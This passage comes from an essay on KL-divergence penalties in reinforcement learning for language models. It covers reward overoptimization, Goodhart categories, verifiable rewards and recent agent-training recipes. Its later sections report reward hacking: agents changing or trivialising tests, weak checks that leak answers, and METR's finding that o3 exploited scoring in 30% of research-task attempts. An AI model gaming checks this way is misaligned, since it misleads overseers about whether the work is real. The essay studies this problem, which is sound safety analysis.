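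This result weakens the case for the penalty as a remedy for Goodhart's law. The penalty kept the policy closer to the base but did not direct the optimization any better toward V. Stopping early also requires knowing when V has peaked, which is hard without a gold model. *Scaling Laws* is not conclusive, though, because Coste and colleagues later found in a similar experiment that a small penalty prevented overoptimization when combined with an ensemble of reward models.

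Hubinger and colleagues added that two policies with the same reward and the same divergence may still behave differently in new situations. The penalised models had a higher U, so they had learned something different. The hope that a trained model is still predicting text depends on how the model generalises, which the gold score does not measure.

The training algorithm, PPO, also limits each update. Gao and colleagues noticed that this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, but they could not explain why.

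They also found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. A divergence that is safe for one method may therefore be too large for the other.

#### Garrabrant's categories in the data

Gao and colleagues used Garrabrant's four categories to interpret the curves. If the only problem were regressional, with independent and normally distributed noise, V would keep rising with U, only more slowly. V eventually fell, so there had to be another problem. They attributed most of the fall, and the constant b, to extremal Goodhart. For example, longer answers may be better in the reward model's training data, but a policy that learns this can keep lengthening its answers after the extra text stops helping.

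Causal Goodhart would look much like noise in this experiment. For example, informative answers might be both longer and better, so length would correlate with quality without causing it. The researchers thought their models were too weak to show adversarial Goodhart, and warned that the curves might no longer hold once models could deliberately manipulate the reward.

The formula also suggests a benefit from collecting fresh human comparisons during training. If developers divide a run of distance d into k equal parts and train a new reward model for each, the predicted score becomes

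V = d(a − b × log d + b × log k).

New comparisons counteract the part of the loss that comes from outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on, but not the part that comes from noise. The prediction assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round can be summed. Gao and colleagues had not tested it.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that methods that train directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model, produce the same curve as reinforcement learning. Overoptimization can therefore occur even when the policy has no explicit score to maximize. Correcting for answer length did not prevent it and may have made it worse.

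### Rewards that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a program. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the model's answer with the correct one, and for a coding task, it runs tests. U is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The model makes many attempts at each task, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

Using a program that compares numbers to compute the reward removes one of the original reasons for the KL penalty, because the program has no training data for the model's outputs to stray from. Kwa and colleagues also showed that a KL penalty can fail when the reward has a heavy tail, which a reward of 0 or 1 can't have.

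The penalty also grows with output length if developers add it up over all the tokens. Suppose a model drifts by an average of 0.01 nats per token and β is 0.02. A 50-token summary then loses 0.01 points, while a 10,000-token chain of reasoning loses 2 points, twice the reward for a correct answer. Developers can lower β or average over tokens, but a model still has to move away from its base to learn a new way of working.

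DAPO, a recipe for training reasoning models that was openly published in 2025, left out the penalty because a model that learns to reason at length moves far from its starting point anyway. Lambert says in *Lecture 10* that many reasoning recipes did the same to improve learning, and that the practice then spread to training agents that use tools. He reports that the developers of GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement", and that the recipes for Moonshot AI's Kimi models, from K2 to K3, have neither a penalty nor a reference policy.

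*Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which Lambert also worked on, presents a training recipe for agents that work through a computer's command line. Its 9-billion-parameter model improved from 20.5% to 29.6% on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 benchmark. Training runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. Lambert reports that a small KL penalty made the collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, so the final recipe sets β to zero.

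Ivison and colleagues instead stabilised training with more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, more attempts per task and more reliable test environments. With fewer environment faults, a run that would have collapsed at 300 steps could train smoothly to 1,000. They considered the penalty as a way to keep training stable and did not test whether it prevented harm.

#### How far a model drifts without the penalty

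Lambert describes research on "RL's Razor", the tendency of reinforcement learning to settle on solutions close to the original model, even without the penalty. The model learns from its own attempts, so it tends to strengthen abilities it already had. In the experiments in this research, KL divergence on the new task closely predicted how much a model forgot of its earlier abilities, and reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than training on fixed examples.

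This tendency protects old abilities, but it doesn't distinguish honest solutions from cheating. If changing a test requires a smaller departure from the base model than solving a hard problem, the tendency favours changing the test. It also has no bound of the kind Taylor proved.

### Drift from the sampler and drift from the base

Recent recipes still limit how far the policy drifts, but they measure the drift from the *sampling policy*, or sampler, which is the copy of the model that generates attempts during training. Another copy, the learner, is trained on those attempts. The two can differ because the learner has been updated since the attempt began, or because they run on different software that rounds numbers differently. The attempts then no longer represent what the learner would do, and training on them can become unstable.

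Lambert thinks this is the main source of trouble for agents, whose attempts may take twenty or more turns. In the Tmax experiments, instability increased when attempts ran past ten turns and did not appear when they had fewer than five.

A limit on drift from the sampler restricts each update, but the sampler keeps moving. Suppose each update moves the model 0.0001 nats of KL divergence from the sampler, which is a distance d of 0.01, the square root of the divergence. If a thousand updates all go in the same direction and their distances add, as Gao and colleagues assumed, d reaches 10 and the KL divergence from the base policy reaches 100 nats. A limit on drift from the base policy would prevent this, because the base policy stays fixed.

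The newer methods also measure drift differently. Ivison and colleagues used DPPO, which ignores a token in training when its probability under the learner differs too much from its probability under the sampler. DPPO uses the difference between the two probabilities instead of their ratio. For example, a rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 makes a token ten times as likely, but the difference is only 0.0009, while a rise from 0.5 to 0.9 makes a token only 1.8 times as likely, but the difference is 0.4.

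DPPO's tolerance of large increases in the probability of rare tokens makes sense for stability, since the ratios for those tokens are noisy. But a quantilizer limits such increases in rare actions. DPPO is thus even further from Taylor's proposal than a KL penalty is, both in the model it compares against and in the changes it tolerates. Lambert reports that the GLM-5 and Kimi recipes also ignore some tokens to control drift from the sampler, each by its own rules.

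### Are verifiable rewards harder to exploit?

Lambert argues that the penalty matters less now because verifiable rewards are "much less prone to overoptimization than reward models". This is plausible for a mathematics problem with a single correct answer. A model can still reach the answer through bad reasoning, but it can't raise its score by writing more or flattering the reader.

Coding agents are a harder case, because passing the tests is only a proxy for writing a program that works. Tests can be incomplete, and an agent that can edit files may be able to change the tests. In Garrabrant's terms, replacing a reward model with tests removes much of the noise but leaves the causal failure, in which the agent interferes with the measurement.

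Ivison and colleagues found many faulty tests in their own data. They had a language model write thousands of command-line tasks, each with a program to check the result, and then had another language model inspect them. The second model flagged 76.4% of the tasks as having checks too weak to enforce a correct solution, and 10.9% as revealing the answer in the files the agent started with. These figures are one model's estimate of how often cheating was possible, not how often an agent cheated.

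After the second model repaired the tasks, training on them raised the agent's score from 59.8% to 65.6% on an easier benchmark and from 27.3% to 29.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, though the smaller gain is within the margin of error. Ivison and colleagues thought the repairs had probably made the agent less likely to rely on shortcuts.

Evaluators have caught finished models cheating at widely varying rates. In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3 had exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at one set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%) at a broader set of software tasks. METR thought o3 probably cheated more on the research tasks because it could see the scoring code there. In the MONA experiments, an ordinarily trained model that wrote its own tests learned to make them trivial.

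Lambert's comparison may still be right on average, since these results don't compare verifiable rewards with reward models on the same tasks. But they show that a verifiable reward can still be easy to cheat, and that the risk depends on how good the check is and whether the agent can access it.

#### Would the penalty have prevented the cheating?

A KL penalty would have helped in some cases. Suppose a base model solves a task honestly 10% of the time and passes by cheating 0.1% of the time. Both kinds of pass earn the same reward, so the best policy under the penalty keeps their ratio, and only about 1% of its passes involve cheating. Without the penalty, any mixture of honest and dishonest passes scores equally well on U, and training may settle on either kind.

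The penalty does much less on a task the model can't solve honestly. If the original model cheats one time in a thousand, training it to cheat every time takes about 6.9 nats of KL divergence. With β at 0.02, the penalty for this is 0.14 points, while the reward for cheating is a full point, so the policy that scores highest after the penalty cheats almost every time. A 0.01-quantilizer would cheat at most one time in ten. Restoring a weak penalty would therefore not be enough to stop agents from cheating on tasks they can't solve honestly, and a strong one would also slow honest learning.

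### What developers rely on now

The penalty remains common where a reward model still supplies the score. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it as part of RLHF and explains that the policy may otherwise exploit the reward model's errors. Use of the penalty may vary by training stage, since a developer can apply it when training a model on human preferences and drop it when training the same model on code.

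For verifiable rewards, the published recipes rely more on task quality and stable training. The Tmax team repaired weak checks, discarded tasks it could not repair, and skipped groups of attempts that all received the same score. Developers may also track KL divergence without penalising it. Lambert notes that a very large value usually means the code has a bug or the model has broken. These measures can remove known loopholes and reveal some failures, but they don't limit the harm from a loophole that nobody has found.

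Most of this evidence comes from developers who publish their methods. OpenAI described its penalty in detail for InstructGPT in 2022, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the full training recipes for their current leading models. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether these companies still penalise drift from a base model, at which stages they do so, or how often their models cheat during training.
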